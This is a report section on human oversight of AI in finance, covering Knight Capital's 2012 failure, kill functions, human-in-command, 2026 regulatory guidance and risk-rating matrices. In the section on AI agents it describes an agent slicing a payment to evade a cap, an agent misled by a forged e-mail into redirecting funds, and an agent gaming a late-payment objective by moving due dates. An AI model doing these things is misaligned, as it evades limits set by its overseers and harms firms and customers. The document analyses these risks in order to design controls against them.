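How much harm a fault does depends on how fast the losses mount and how long people take to end them:

loss before a stop = loss per minute × (minutes to detect + minutes to decide + minutes to act)

Suppose a fault stops the fraud model from flagging anything. The bank then misses 900 extra frauds a day, which at £200 each costs it £125 a minute. If the monitor takes an hour to notice, find the cause and switch to the fallback, the fault costs £7,500. A bank can absorb that loss, so a person can intervene quickly enough.

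Knight Capital's staff did not intervene fast enough when the firm's order router failed in 2012. The router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges, contained no AI. At the time, the firm handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

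In late July, a technician installing new code missed one of the router's eight servers. That server still held an old function, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. When the market opened on 1 August, the new type of order triggered it. The old function no longer counted the shares it had already traded, so it kept sending orders long after it had filled the customers' requests. From 212 small customer orders, Knight made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short (sold without owning) another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million.

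Knight's loss averaged about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes, though it did not accrue steadily, because Knight realised it on the positions it had built up. At the average rate, five extra minutes would add about $51 million. Staff at a firm willing to lose $1 million on such a fault would have about six seconds to detect the problem, decide what to do and do it.

Senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened, so detection was not the main difficulty. From about 8:01, nearly an hour and a half before trading began, an internal system had sent 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and an error in the old function. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they came in.

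Knight's staff spent most of the time trying to diagnose and repair the fault. The growing position sat in an account that collected trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where it came from. The monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts, didn't show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Engineers then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off the old function on those as well.

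Knight had put a $2 million limit on the account, but hadn't connected it to anything that could block an order. Its unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic block at that limit could have stopped the router almost at once. Even without one, staff could have disconnected the router before looking for the cause, which would have avoided most of the delay from diagnosis. They had no procedure for doing so, and the SEC found that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The firm paid $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) brought under its market access rule.

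### Why people who rarely act do so late

Most monitors spend their shifts watching a system that is working. Gaube and colleagues say that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring because they can't sustain their vigilance. They cite a 2025 review by Klein and Feltmate of 75 years of research on the "vigilance decrement", the tendency to miss more signals the longer one has been watching for them. The Uber crash described earlier shows how this can look in practice. Gaube and colleagues don't say how quickly the decrement sets in for people who monitor AI, so a bank can't use their paper to set a safe shift length.

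Monitors can be slow to act on rare faults even when they aren't bored. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, in which a person gathers clues until there is enough evidence to justify stepping in. The rarer faults are, the more clues the person needs. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the system has a fault at any given moment, and each clue doubles the odds. The monitor needs ten clues before a fault is more likely than not. If the clues arrive a minute apart, even a perfectly attentive monitor who waits until then takes ten minutes to act.

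Monitors shouldn't wait for ten clues if stopping is cheap. If a needless pause costs £10,000 and an unstopped fault costs £1 million, pausing makes sense once the chance of a fault reaches about 1%, which takes only four clues. The bank can save six minutes by telling its monitors this in advance and not blaming them for needless pauses, because a monitor who has to justify every false alarm will sensibly wait for the other six clues.

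Monitors also get out of practice, like the credit officers who only approve loans, and this slows them further once they decide to act. Gaube and colleagues cite evidence of similar skill loss among doctors who use AI during colonoscopies. Someone who has never stopped the system may have to look up how to do it, whom to call and what the fallback does. Regular drills can shorten this part of the delay, but they don't help anyone notice the fault sooner.

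### Automatic limits and kill functions

Training can't get a person's response time down to six seconds, so trading rules require firms to build some of the safeguards into their software. The US market access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), already applied when Knight failed. It requires brokers to have controls that reject an order if it would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit, if its price or size is out of range, or if it looks like a duplicate. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule, which doesn't mention a kill switch.

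The EU's rules do. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), often called RTS 6, covers investment firms that trade by algorithm, and follows much the same order as the working parts above:

- Before deployment, the firm limits how many instruments the algorithm may trade, how large its orders and positions may be, and how many venues it may use.
- Before each order goes out, software checks its price, value and volume, and caps the number of messages the firm can send.
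- After a set number of repeated executions, the system switches itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.
- During trading, the trader in charge and an independent risk function both monitor in real time, with alerts within five seconds of an event.
- In an emergency, the firm can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. The regulation calls this "kill functionality".

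At Knight's average rate, a firm would lose about $850,000 in the five seconds allowed for an alert to appear, and roughly another $10 million for every minute its staff spent thinking, so alerts can't replace blocks. A kill function cancels only orders that haven't yet gone through. If Knight had used one after ten minutes, it would still have owned everything it had bought by then. The European Commission therefore also requires firms to have a plan for managing open positions and a way to shut down without disrupting the market, and to test these arrangements every year.

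The EU rules remain in force. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which isn't binding, explains how ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, expects national supervisors to apply them. Firms must have hard blocks, which stop an order and which a trader can't lift or get around by slicing the order into smaller pieces. The briefing also strongly recommends soft blocks, which warn the trader at a lower level and can be overridden. To keep traders from clicking through the warning, ESMA suggests requiring an active step, such as retyping the order details. A firm that buys its algorithms from a supplier must be able to suspend them without the supplier's consent.

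ESMA also says that the algorithmic trading rules apply if software chooses an order's price, timing or quantity, even if a trader approves every order. That approval doesn't replace automatic limits, and at high volumes a trader would probably miss problems that the limits would catch. The EU's AI Act doesn't currently list AI trading systems as high-risk, so firms' oversight duties come mainly from these trading rules.

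The UK keeps its own version of the EU standard in the FCA's *Chapter II Resilience of Trading Systems* (2017), last updated in October 2025. In the US, brokers are still subject to the market access rule. The *Market Access Rule* chapter of the 2026 oversight report from FINRA, the brokerage industry's regulator, lists the faults its examiners find. Some firms set their limits at unreasonable levels, and others raise them for a day without making sure that they go back down. Some exempt certain types of order from their price checks. Automatic limits work at machine speed, but only on the orders they cover. Knight's price check in 2012 didn't cover orders that arrived before the market opened, including the 212 that caused the trouble.

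### When the monitored system is an AI agent

A fraud model can do only a few things to a payment, and a trading algorithm sends, changes and cancels orders. Firms can set limits on these systems in pounds, shares or messages per second. Limits are harder to set for an AI agent, which may read e-mails, edit records, write to customers and move money in one task, because no single unit covers all these actions. This is a practical problem because many UK financial firms already let agents act within predefined rules.

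An agent that pays an insurer's suppliers might receive a forged e-mail in the morning and update a supplier's bank details. In the afternoon it pays a genuine £48,000 invoice, and the money goes to the forger. Each action looks normal by itself, and neither exceeds any sensible size limit. To catch this, the monitoring software has to connect the two, for example by holding every payment to an account whose details changed in the past week.

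An agent may also get around a limit without anyone intending it to. If the insurer caps payments at £10,000, an agent trying to settle a £25,000 invoice might make three smaller payments. ESMA's ban on slicing blocked orders addresses the same behaviour by human traders. The insurer needs to cap the total paid to each supplier as well as each payment. It could also adapt the EU's rule on repeated executions, so that the agent switches off after, say, 50 changes to supplier records and stays off until someone restarts it.

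Stopping an agent can leave work half done. It may have changed the bank details but not yet told the supplier, or passed a file to a second agent that is still running. Cancelling its pending actions doesn't recall an e-mail it has already sent. Reaching a safe state therefore requires a list of unfinished tasks and a known way to undo each kind of action. It also requires dealing with the other agents that were using the first one's results.

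Gaube and colleagues warn that real-time oversight may not be feasible for systems made of several interacting models or agents, and suggest that such systems may need guardrails before deployment. How well these guardrails work for agents in finance is an open question, but firms may need them because a monitor may react too late to prevent some losses. The reaction-time formula assumes that losses build up minute by minute, as they did at Knight. The £48,000 payment causes its whole loss at once, so a monitor who reacts in ten seconds saves no more than one who takes an hour, unless the bank can still recall the money. The insurer therefore has to block such payments or have someone approve them beforehand, and leave the monitor to watch the actions it can still undo.

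## Human-in-command: people decide whether and how the system is used

The insurer whose agent paid a forger could have prevented the loss long beforehand by barring any one agent from both changing bank details and paying invoices, or by leaving supplier payments to its accounts staff. Human-in-command is the authority to make such decisions about whether to use a system and on what terms.

### The 2017 opinion

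The idea comes from *Artificial Intelligence*, an opinion that the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) adopted on 31 May 2017. Catelijne Muller, who led the work, wanted an approach in which "machines remain machines and people retain control over these machines at all times", according to the EESC's announcement. Besides having technical control, people should decide "if, when and how AI is used in our daily lives", including which tasks they hand over to it, such as certain jobs, care and medical decisions.

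Deciding whether machines should make medical decisions at all doesn't require opening a patient's file, whereas approval and monitoring deal with a system that is already running.

Muller and the committee were thinking about society as much as individual firms. They identified concerns in 11 areas, from privacy to warfare, and wanted governments, employers, unions and scientists to help address them. A bank therefore shares command with lawmakers. Its board can decide to use a credit model, but it can't take away an applicant's legal right to contest an automated refusal.

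### Authority over the system, or advice to a person

"Human-in-command" has two meanings. The first is authority over the whole system, which AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* describes as shaping how people use and evaluate systems over time. It can be combined with case-by-case approval, monitoring, or both. The second is the strictest form of oversight, in which a person makes every decision and the system only advises.

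According to Agence Europe's *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence*, Muller thought people should make high-risk decisions, possibly with a machine's help. She wanted a human "in command" in other cases, where the machine could decide provided that a person could explain its reasons.

The stricter meaning probably comes partly from frameworks that match human oversight to risk, such as the one proposed by Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), who discuss all three forms. When the three names appear on a scale of risk, readers naturally look for the one that means the most human involvement, and "command" sounds like it.

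In the loan example, if command means authority over the system, the lender's board authorises the model, decides which loans it may handle and can withdraw it. The model may still refuse the applicant with a 17% estimated risk without anyone reading the file. If command means that the system only advises, an officer decides that application and the other 1,999 that day, treating the 17% as one piece of evidence.

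A lender can have authority over individual decisions without authority over the system, or the reverse. Suppose its officers decide every loan themselves, but the parent company chose the model, the supplier retrains it monthly, and the lender has no right to refuse a new version. Nobody at the lender controls the system that advises the officers. In this report, human-in-command means authority over the system, and an arrangement in which people make individual decisions with the system's advice is decision support.

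Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework* (second edition, 2020) adds the label "human-over-the-loop" for someone who supervises a running system, can adjust its settings and can take over when something unexpected happens. One of the framework's examples is a driver using satellite navigation, who can change the route during the trip. This is the same as human-on-the-loop, although the name suggests command. Singapore's "human-in-the-loop", in which the person keeps full control and the AI only recommends, is close to decision support. The framework has no label for command, although organisations are supposed to weigh their commercial aims against the risks before they deploy a system.

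### Five powers and who holds them

A board needs specific powers to be in command of a model, and someone must hold each one. The table shows one sensible way to divide them.

| Power | Example in lending | Holder in a bank | Holder in an asset manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a use | Keep the model out of mortgages | The board, or its committee for new products | The board |
| Set objectives and limits | Adopt the 14% cut-off and cap daily lending | The credit committee, within the board's limits on risk | The investment committee, within each fund's mandate |
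| Choose which cases need approval | Send loans above £10,000 to an officer | The head of lending, with the chief risk officer's agreement | The chief investment officer, with the chief risk officer's agreement |
| Suspend the system | Switch to simple rules or manual review | The chief risk officer, or a duty manager out of hours | The chief risk officer or the head of trading |
| Answer for results | Explain losses and unfair refusals | The senior manager responsible for lending | The senior manager responsible for investment |

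Limits on scale are especially useful when mistakes stay hidden. Suppose the model approves 1,200 loans a day and estimates an average default risk of 5%. With the same profit and loss per loan as before, the lender expects to make £390,000 a day. If the true risk is 10%, the expected profit is £180,000. Monitoring the approval rate won't reveal this, because the model is approving as many loans as usual.

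If it takes 180 days before enough borrowers miss payments to reveal the fault, the lender will have earned £37.8 million less than it expected. Had the board capped the model at 200 approvals a day until the first results came in, the shortfall would have been £6.3 million. The cap limits the loss even if nobody notices the fault, but officers must handle the remaining applications or the lender must turn the business away.

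The power to suspend a system is of little use if the firm can't operate without it. Knight, for example, had no procedure for disconnecting its router. A bank that has let its credit officers go and buys its model from an outside company may have to stop lending if it suspends the model. The FCA has raised the general problem more than once. In March 2026 it identified reliance on outside providers as a source of concentration risk for asset managers, according to Buzzacott's *AI in asset management*. A bank can test whether it can lend without the model by switching it off for a day.

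UK law requires someone to answer for results but lets firms decide who. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named executives personally accountable to regulators for parts of a firm's business, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that it contains no prescribed responsibility for AI. The consultancy Agentic AI Associates most often sees the chief operations officer in charge of back-office AI and the chief risk officer in charge of checking models. *AI governance for financial services firms* recommends that the executives whose business areas use a model answer for its decisions, though a firm may also consider giving one senior manager overall responsibility.

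For lending, there is a good case for choosing the business executive. The head of lending knows what the model is for and can change how staff use it, whereas a single "head of AI" might be responsible for dozens of systems without running any of the businesses that depend on them. But the head of lending may earn a bonus on loan volume and would then be slow to suspend a model that approves too many loans, so the table gives the power to suspend to the chief risk officer.

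### Combining command, monitoring and approval

A lender can use different forms of oversight for different loans. Suppose the board allows the model to decide loans of up to £10,000. The credit committee sends officers every larger application, plus any from applicants whose estimated risk is between 10% and 18%. Officers then receive 420 applications a day, and the model decides the other 1,580.

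At ten minutes each, the 420 files take 70 of the ten officers' 80 hours. The officers spend the other ten hours checking 60 of the model's own decisions, picked at random. An analyst monitors the approval rate and can switch the model off. Because the random checks come too late to meet the UK test, the lender still owes the 1,580 applicants the legal safeguards for automated decisions.

Some faults show up in the approval rate, and others in the officers' overrides. If a data feed fails one morning and every applicant's income reads zero, approvals collapse and the analyst pauses the model within the hour. If the model refuses slightly too many people with irregular earnings, the approval rate barely moves, but the officers keep overriding refusals for the same reason. Each officer can correct only their own files, but the credit committee can read the override records, see the pattern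 and have the model changed.

The board can also approve the model for a limited period. If approval lapses after 12 months, someone has to review the year's defaults, overrides and complaints and decide whether to renew it. Without an end date, the model stays in use until somebody finds a reason to stop it, and staff have little cause to look for one.

Firms already combine controls this way in cyber security. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA multi firm frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026) lists limits on what models may do, human approval for higher-risk actions and restricted access to sensitive systems. AI is automating more of this work, but the firms told the FCA that human oversight remained critical.

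### What regulators said in 2026

Regulators spent much of 2026 discussing how far financial firms can rely on case-by-case approval. In February the Bank of England published a summary of its roundtables with firms. *After Human-in-the-Loop* (Shaping Tomorrow, 2026) quotes the summary as recording that human-in-the-loop was "challenged by the rise of agentic AI" and that traditional model validation "wouldn't be sustainable" as agents spread. The firms wanted more testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. These were the views of firms that would save money by employing fewer reviewers, so Shaping Tomorrow goes too far in calling them a concession by regulators.

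*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among the G20 countries, expressed similar doubts in May and suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important. In the US, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators had already clarified that their guidance on model risk "does not apply to generative or agentic AI". Until the regulators replace that guidance, American banks have to work out for themselves how to check such systems.

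In June, the FSB (2026) published draft guidance that proposed 12 "sound practices" to help boards and senior managers. The first four are, in effect, advice to banks on Muller's "if, when and how". They inform a firm's decision on whether and how to adopt AI, and at what scale, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026).

The draft also listed six forms of human oversight, which Freshfields' *AI in financial services* (2026) describes as a range from a person approving every decision to "high-level human command". The range includes kill switches and ways for customers to contest a result. Command is at the opposite end from case-by-case approval, so the FSB was not using the term to mean decision support.

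Shankar, responding to the draft as an individual, objected that the FSB's list didn't require oversight to be independent of the system being overseen. In one of the draft's examples, a person steps in when the AI's output has low confidence, but this trigger misses errors that the AI makes with high confidence. A lender can avoid this problem by choosing triggers that the model can't influence, such as the size of the loan or a recent change to the customer's bank details. The same objection applies to using one AI to check another, which some securities regulators are already trying, if both are likely to make the same mistakes.

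The final guidance came out on 15 October. *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Express Tribune, reports that the FSB wants firms to set "clear, risk-based triggers for when AI agents must seek human approval". This is compatible with the doubts officials raised in May. A person approves the cases that someone in command has selected, and the firm stays accountable for the rest.

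According to CFi.CN's *FSB警告自主AI风险上升 金融机构须强化人类监督* (2026), the FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees" and now warns that AI reasons differently from people and may interpret its objectives in unexpected ways. For example, if a lender asked an employee to reduce late payments, the employee would probably understand that this means helping borrowers to pay. An agent given the same objective might move the due dates, so that fewer payments count as late but the lender gets its money no sooner. Setting an agent's objective therefore includes ruling out unwanted ways of meeting it.

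The UK's FCA has been less prescriptive. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* explains that the review set out a spectrum along which people move from doing tasks themselves to setting boundaries, granting permissions and overseeing outcomes. If the review is right, command will make up a growing share of people's work in finance.

The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, gives examples of good and poor practice drawn from the regulator's supervision and testing schemes. The examples cover the treatment of customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to a Latham & Watkins summary in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). They are meant to help firms apply existing rules, since the FCA doesn't plan to write new ones for AI. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on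 AI providers* that they include a warning about "overreliance" on AI providers.

Lawyers disagree about how much the examples will change. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that some expect enforcement, because the FCA had found failings at more than 200 firms. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thought the findings did little to clarify what the regulator expects (Investment Week, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026). The FCA added a page of expectations for AI agents on 24 November and reminded firms that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers (Professional Adviser, *FCA warning on agentic AI*, 2026), but it is less clear what they must do to meet those obligations.

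### Too far away to see the harm

People in command mostly see totals, which can look healthy while a few customers are treated badly. Suppose five people apply every day in the same position as the applicant whose bank cancelled two direct debits by mistake. Each has a true risk of 8%, but the missed payments push the model's estimate above 18%, so the model refuses them all and no officer sees their files.

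Over 20 working days, the lender wrongly refuses 100 people. This lowers the approval rate for automated decisions by about 0.3 percentage points, which looks like ordinary variation. It also costs the lender £22,000 in lost profit, compared with the £390,000 it expects to earn in a single day. Even a board that reads every report it receives could therefore miss these wrongful refusals.

The officers' random checks would pick up about four of the 100 cases in a month. An officer would recognise the mistake only by phoning the applicant, and someone would then have to notice that the four files had the same cause. Complaints may work better. If one refused applicant in ten complains and the lender records why, it will have ten complaints about cancelled direct debits by the end of the month. The "contest" mechanisms on the FSB's list can therefore inform the people in command as well as help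 the customer who complains. But they depend on customers knowing that something went wrong, and an applicant who receives a refusal with no explanation may give up.

The objection holds when the people in command look only at totals. But having an officer approve each case isn't necessarily better. An officer with 2.4 minutes per file might not phone these applicants either, and one who did would correct one file and leave the model unchanged.

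The people in command can also cause harm directly. In the Robodebt scheme, management pressured reviewers to rush. Giving leaders more authority would not have helped the welfare recipients unless those leaders had wanted to hear about the errors.

### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish's cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both, the operators took much of the blame although the automated systems had contributed.

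If the lender is later found to have discriminated, the credit officer with 2.4 minutes per file is an obvious candidate for blame, because the lender's records will show that a person approved every refusal. Naming a senior manager as responsible moves the blame to someone with more power, which is one of the better arguments for human-in-command. Unlike the officer, the head of lending can hire more officers, narrow the model's use or suspend it.

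Firms and lawyers have complained that the UK regime could still hold senior managers accountable for AI systems they don't fully understand. HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports the argument that this is unduly burdensome. Davidson (2026), in *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers*, describes legal experts who fear that gaps in the rules could leave managers responsible for AI failures.

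The FCA considers it reasonable to expect a senior manager to have some understanding of the model, according to HCR Law. Under the regime, fault also depends on whether the manager took reasonable steps, so a bad result alone doesn't establish it. A manager can know which loans a model handles, how often officers overrule it and what happens when it is switched off without being able to trace every calculation. A manager who can't find out these things has good reason to refuse to authorise the model, and one who authorised it without asking has a weaker claim to be blameless.

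This answer works only if the manager could have refused. If the board has already signed a five-year contract, the supplier retrains the model without notice, and the lending manager can neither inspect a new version nor go back to the old one, "reasonable steps" may amount to little more than e-mailing concerns. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the regime will stay in place after the review, though lawyers expect the FCA to clarify how it applies to autonomous AI. In the meantime, managers can protect themselves and their customers by accepting responsibility for a model only once they have written authority to suspend it.

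## How risk is rated and matched to a form of oversight

A manager with authority over a lending model still has to decide which loans need an officer's approval and which the model can settle alone. The usual advice is to involve people more as the risk rises. To follow it, a firm needs a way to rate risk and a form of oversight for each rating.

Muller's early version of the rule, which Agence Europe reported in June 2018, left high-risk decisions to people, with machines assisting at most. It gave no test for whether a decision is high-risk, so a lender would know that an officer has to decide a high-risk loan, but not whether a £5,000 loan counts as one.

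### Model influence and decision consequence

*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) offers a test for matching oversight to risk. It treats risk as depending on the decision a system is used for, not as a fixed property of the system. The same credit model is riskier when used to decide mortgage applications than when used to choose which customers get a leaflet.

They rate each use on two dimensions. Model influence is how much weight the system's output carries compared with other evidence, such as an expert's judgement. Decision consequence is how much harm a wrong decision would do, judged by its severity, its probability and the chance of catching the error in time. Each can be low, medium or high, which gives nine combinations:

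| | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High influence** | Medium | Medium-high | High |
| **Medium influence** | Low-medium | Medium | Medium-high |
| **Low influence** | Low | Low-medium | Medium |

Kandikatla and Radeljić adapted the matrix from a 2018 standard on computer models of medical devices by ASME, an American engineering society. An engineer assessing a new heart valve may have bench tests and clinical results as well as a simulation, so it makes sense to ask how much the decision depends on the simulation.

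The ratings are equivalent to adding two scores, with one point for low, two for medium and three for high. A total of two is low risk, and each extra point raises the rating by one step, up to high risk at six.

Kandikatla and Radeljić then match the ratings to forms of oversight:

- For low to medium risk, they recommend human-on-the-loop.
- For medium to medium-high risk, they recommend human-in-the-loop.
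- For the highest risk, they recommend human-in-command, in its stricter sense of decision support.

Two of the worked examples are from outside finance. A system that predicts which students will struggle has high influence and medium consequence, so the risk is medium-high and a teacher or counsellor checks each prediction before acting on it. A system that books patients' appointments has medium influence and low consequence, so staff only monitor it.

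### Rating a card payment and a loan

Nobody reviews a card payment before the bank's system blocks it, so the system's influence is high. One wrongful block usually does little harm and the customer notices straight away, so the consequence is low. Together these make the risk medium, for which the mapping allows either monitoring or case-by-case approval. Kandikatla and Radeljić say that monitoring may be acceptable for fraud detection, but the number of payments decides the choice here, because people cannot approve a million payments a day one by one.

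The rating also depends on whether the bank counts one mistake or all the mistakes that a fault would cause. Missing one fraud costs the bank £200. If the model stops flagging fraud altogether, the extra losses come to £180,000 a day, which the bank might call a medium consequence. The risk is then medium-high, so under the mapping a person must approve every payment. A quicker alarm and an automatic fallback would help more. Kandikatla and Radeljić also recommend fail-safes, but a bank can't tell from the matrix when it needs a fail-safe more than another reviewer.

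In the worked example for finance, bank loans, the model's influence is rated high because its output directly affects people's access to credit. The consequence is also rated high, because mistakes can lead to financial losses, regulatory penalties, a damaged reputation and breaches of fair-lending rules. The overall risk is therefore high, which calls for human-in-command oversight. A loan officer or risk manager reviews the model's recommendations, considers circumstances such as a recent job change, and approves or overrides them. The reviewer can also pause the model if they detect systematic bias.

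Yet earlier in the same paper, Kandikatla and Radeljić say that credit approval typically requires human-in-the-loop review. The officer's daily work might be the same under either label, since human-in-the-loop normally means reviewing a recommendation and then approving or overriding it. The power to pause the model belongs to the other reading of human-in-command, which is authority over the whole system. A lender could therefore implement the worked example with an ordinary approval screen, even though under the mapping a high-risk system should only advise.

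Another lender might not rate the loan as high-risk. The lender from the earlier examples loses £3,000 on a default, a small sum for a bank. A wrongful refusal may leave the applicant with a much more expensive loan elsewhere, and the lender will probably never discover the mistake. Kandikatla and Radeljić list severity, probability and detectability but don't explain how to combine them, or whose losses to count. An analyst who thinks mainly of the lender could rate the consequence as medium, which leads to human-in-the-loop, while one who thinks of the applicant could rate it as high, which leads to decision support.

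### Gaps in the matrix

Medium risk appears in both the human-on-the-loop and the human-in-the-loop ranges, so a firm has to choose between them for the three of the matrix's nine combinations that are rated medium. Kandikatla and Radeljić also use the ratings inconsistently. The matrix has five, but their summary table leaves out low-medium, and another passage recommends human-in-the-loop for "high- or medium-risk contexts".

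A firm could fix the overlap by looking at the consequence alone. It would monitor decisions with low consequences, such as card payments, and have a person approve those with medium or high consequences. This rule is easy to write into a policy, but the combined rating would no longer decide the cases where a firm most needs help.

Adding the two dimensions together can also give the same rating to systems with very different risks. A system that chooses by itself which reminder e-mail a customer gets and one that makes a minor contribution to a £50 million loan decision are both rated medium risk. Suppose a bad e-mail costs the bank £1 and the system has all the influence, while a bad loan costs £5 million and the system has a tenth of the influence. Multiplying influence by cost gives £1 for the e-mail and £500,000 for the loan. These figures are crude, but no bank would want to oversee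 the two systems in the same way.

It's also hard to see how a system that acts alone could be low-risk. If nobody checks its output, its influence is high, which puts it in the top row of the matrix, where every risk rating is at least medium. Kandikatla and Radeljić avoid this in the clinic example by rating the booking system's influence as medium because it makes no safety-critical decisions, but that reason concerns consequence rather than influence. The system mostly books appointments on its own, so its influence is high and its risk should be medium.

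### When oversight changes the rating

A more serious difficulty is that the model's influence depends on the form of oversight. Suppose the lender rates its loans as high-risk and switches to decision support. Officers then treat the model's score as one piece of evidence among many, so its influence becomes low. High consequence and low influence give a medium risk rating, for which the mapping permits monitoring. If the lender then lets the model decide while an analyst monitors it, the model's influence is high again, and so is the risk.

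The lender can escape this cycle by having officers approve each loan and give the model's output medium weight. The model then has medium influence on a high-consequence decision, so the risk is medium-high, which matches the human-in-the-loop review already in place. Kandikatla and Radeljić give credit approval two different forms of oversight, perhaps because the risk is high when nobody reviews a loan and medium-high when an officer does.

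Firms can rate a risk twice. They first rate the inherent risk, which is the risk without any controls, to choose the form of oversight. They then rate the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with controls in place, to check whether it is acceptable. Singapore's guidelines for financial firms involve both ratings, according to Mondaq's *Navigating AI risk management in financial institutions in Singapore*.

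The drawback of rating twice is that if the inherent rating assumes nobody reviews the output, any system that could settle a decision has high influence, and only the top row of the matrix is used. This loses little in practice, because the firm then chooses how much influence the system has and can measure it, for example by counting how often officers drop their own first view in favour of the model's. If they nearly always do, the model has high influence, whatever the arrangement is called in the lender's policy.

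The residual rating needs measurements too. Suppose the model makes 100 wrong proposals a day. Officers with ten minutes per file might catch 60 of them, leaving 40 to reach customers, while officers with 2.4 minutes might catch ten, leaving 90. Both groups are in the loop, so a firm that lowers the risk rating merely because a person approves each loan is assuming the review is effective when it ought to test that.

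### The scales regulators use

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued its guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that they apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Firms can tailor their approach to their own risk profile, according to *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (Xinhua, 2026).

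MAS had put a draft out for consultation in November 2025. Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice* explains the three factors that the draft asked firms to consider for each use of AI:

- Impact is what a failure would do to the firm, its customers and others.
- Complexity depends on the technology, the data and how the firm applies them.
- Reliance depends on how much autonomy the system has and how much human oversight there is.

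Impact is close to decision consequence, and reliance is close to model influence. Because reliance explicitly includes human oversight, a firm that used only one rating could lower it by adding a reviewer of doubtful value. MAS did address the quality of the review. According to Mondaq's summary, oversight should allow for automation bias and "decision fatigue", and firms should document interventions.

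Complexity was the controversial factor. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for Asian securities firms, told MAS that complexity was neither a reliable nor a "future-proofed" measure of risk. It wanted ratings to depend on how a firm uses AI, how heavily the firm relies on it and what harm could result. ASIFMA's members would save money if fewer systems counted as risky, but their argument has some merit. Knight Capital's router did great harm without containing any AI, and a bank might use an extremely complex language model for a low-risk task such as tidying up meeting notes.

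Still, complexity makes mistakes harder to find. A credit officer can check by hand whether a simple rule rejected someone for being under 18, but can't do the same for a model with thousands of inputs. Complexity therefore fits best under detectability, where it raises the rating only if a mistake would also matter.

ASIFMA also objected to fixed categories. It argued that whether a tool is internal or client-facing should inform the rating but not determine it, and asked MAS to clarify whether any AI used in regulated activities would automatically be high-risk. It cited Hong Kong as a jurisdiction that considers the overall risk of each application.

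Hong Kong does have one fixed category, however. In November 2024 its Securities and Futures Commission told the firms it licenses to treat generative language models as high-risk when they provide investment recommendations, advice or research to clients. It expects firms to have a person check the output for factual accuracy before a client sees it. An app that uses a language model to write fund recommendations would count as high-risk, even for a saver investing £50 a month. The rule is easy to apply, and firms can't choose a lower rating. But a factual check may not reveal that an accurately described fund is unsuitable for the client.

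Singapore's older *Model AI Governance Framework*, which covers all industries, uses a grid of severity and probability of harm. Wrongful card blocks would be frequent but mild, while a bad mortgage decision would be rarer and more serious. The grid has no separate scale for influence, so adding a reviewer doesn't automatically lower the rating. The framework also lists other factors for organisations to consider, including whether harm is reversible and whether a person can feasibly take part. It gives high-speed trading as an example where having a human in the loop would be unfeasible. Kandikatla and Radeljić acknowledge that review causes delays, but their matrix doesn't account for feasibility.

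For insurers in the EU, the relevant document is the *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management* (2025) from EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority. The Opinion is addressed to national supervisors and explains how existing insurance law applies to AI. It calls the approach "risk-based and proportionate", which leaves supervisors to judge whether an insurer's controls suit a particular use.

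Singapore's requirements for oversight and risk management systems apply from 7 October 2027, and those for controls over a system's life cycle and for staff and technical capability apply from 7 October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert. MAS also plans to consult firms in 2027 on whether AI agents need further guidance.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI. In finance, the list covers systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness or produce their credit scores, such as consumer loan models, and systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals' life and health insurance. It makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud, such as those that block suspicious card payments. The list doesn't include models that assess loans to companies or apps that recommend funds.

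A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it doesn't materially influence the decision, for example because it only does a narrow preparatory task. This exemption resembles a test of model influence, but it doesn't cover systems that profile people, as credit scoring does. A lender therefore can't take its credit model out of the high-risk category by adding an officer, and the circular rating described above doesn't arise.

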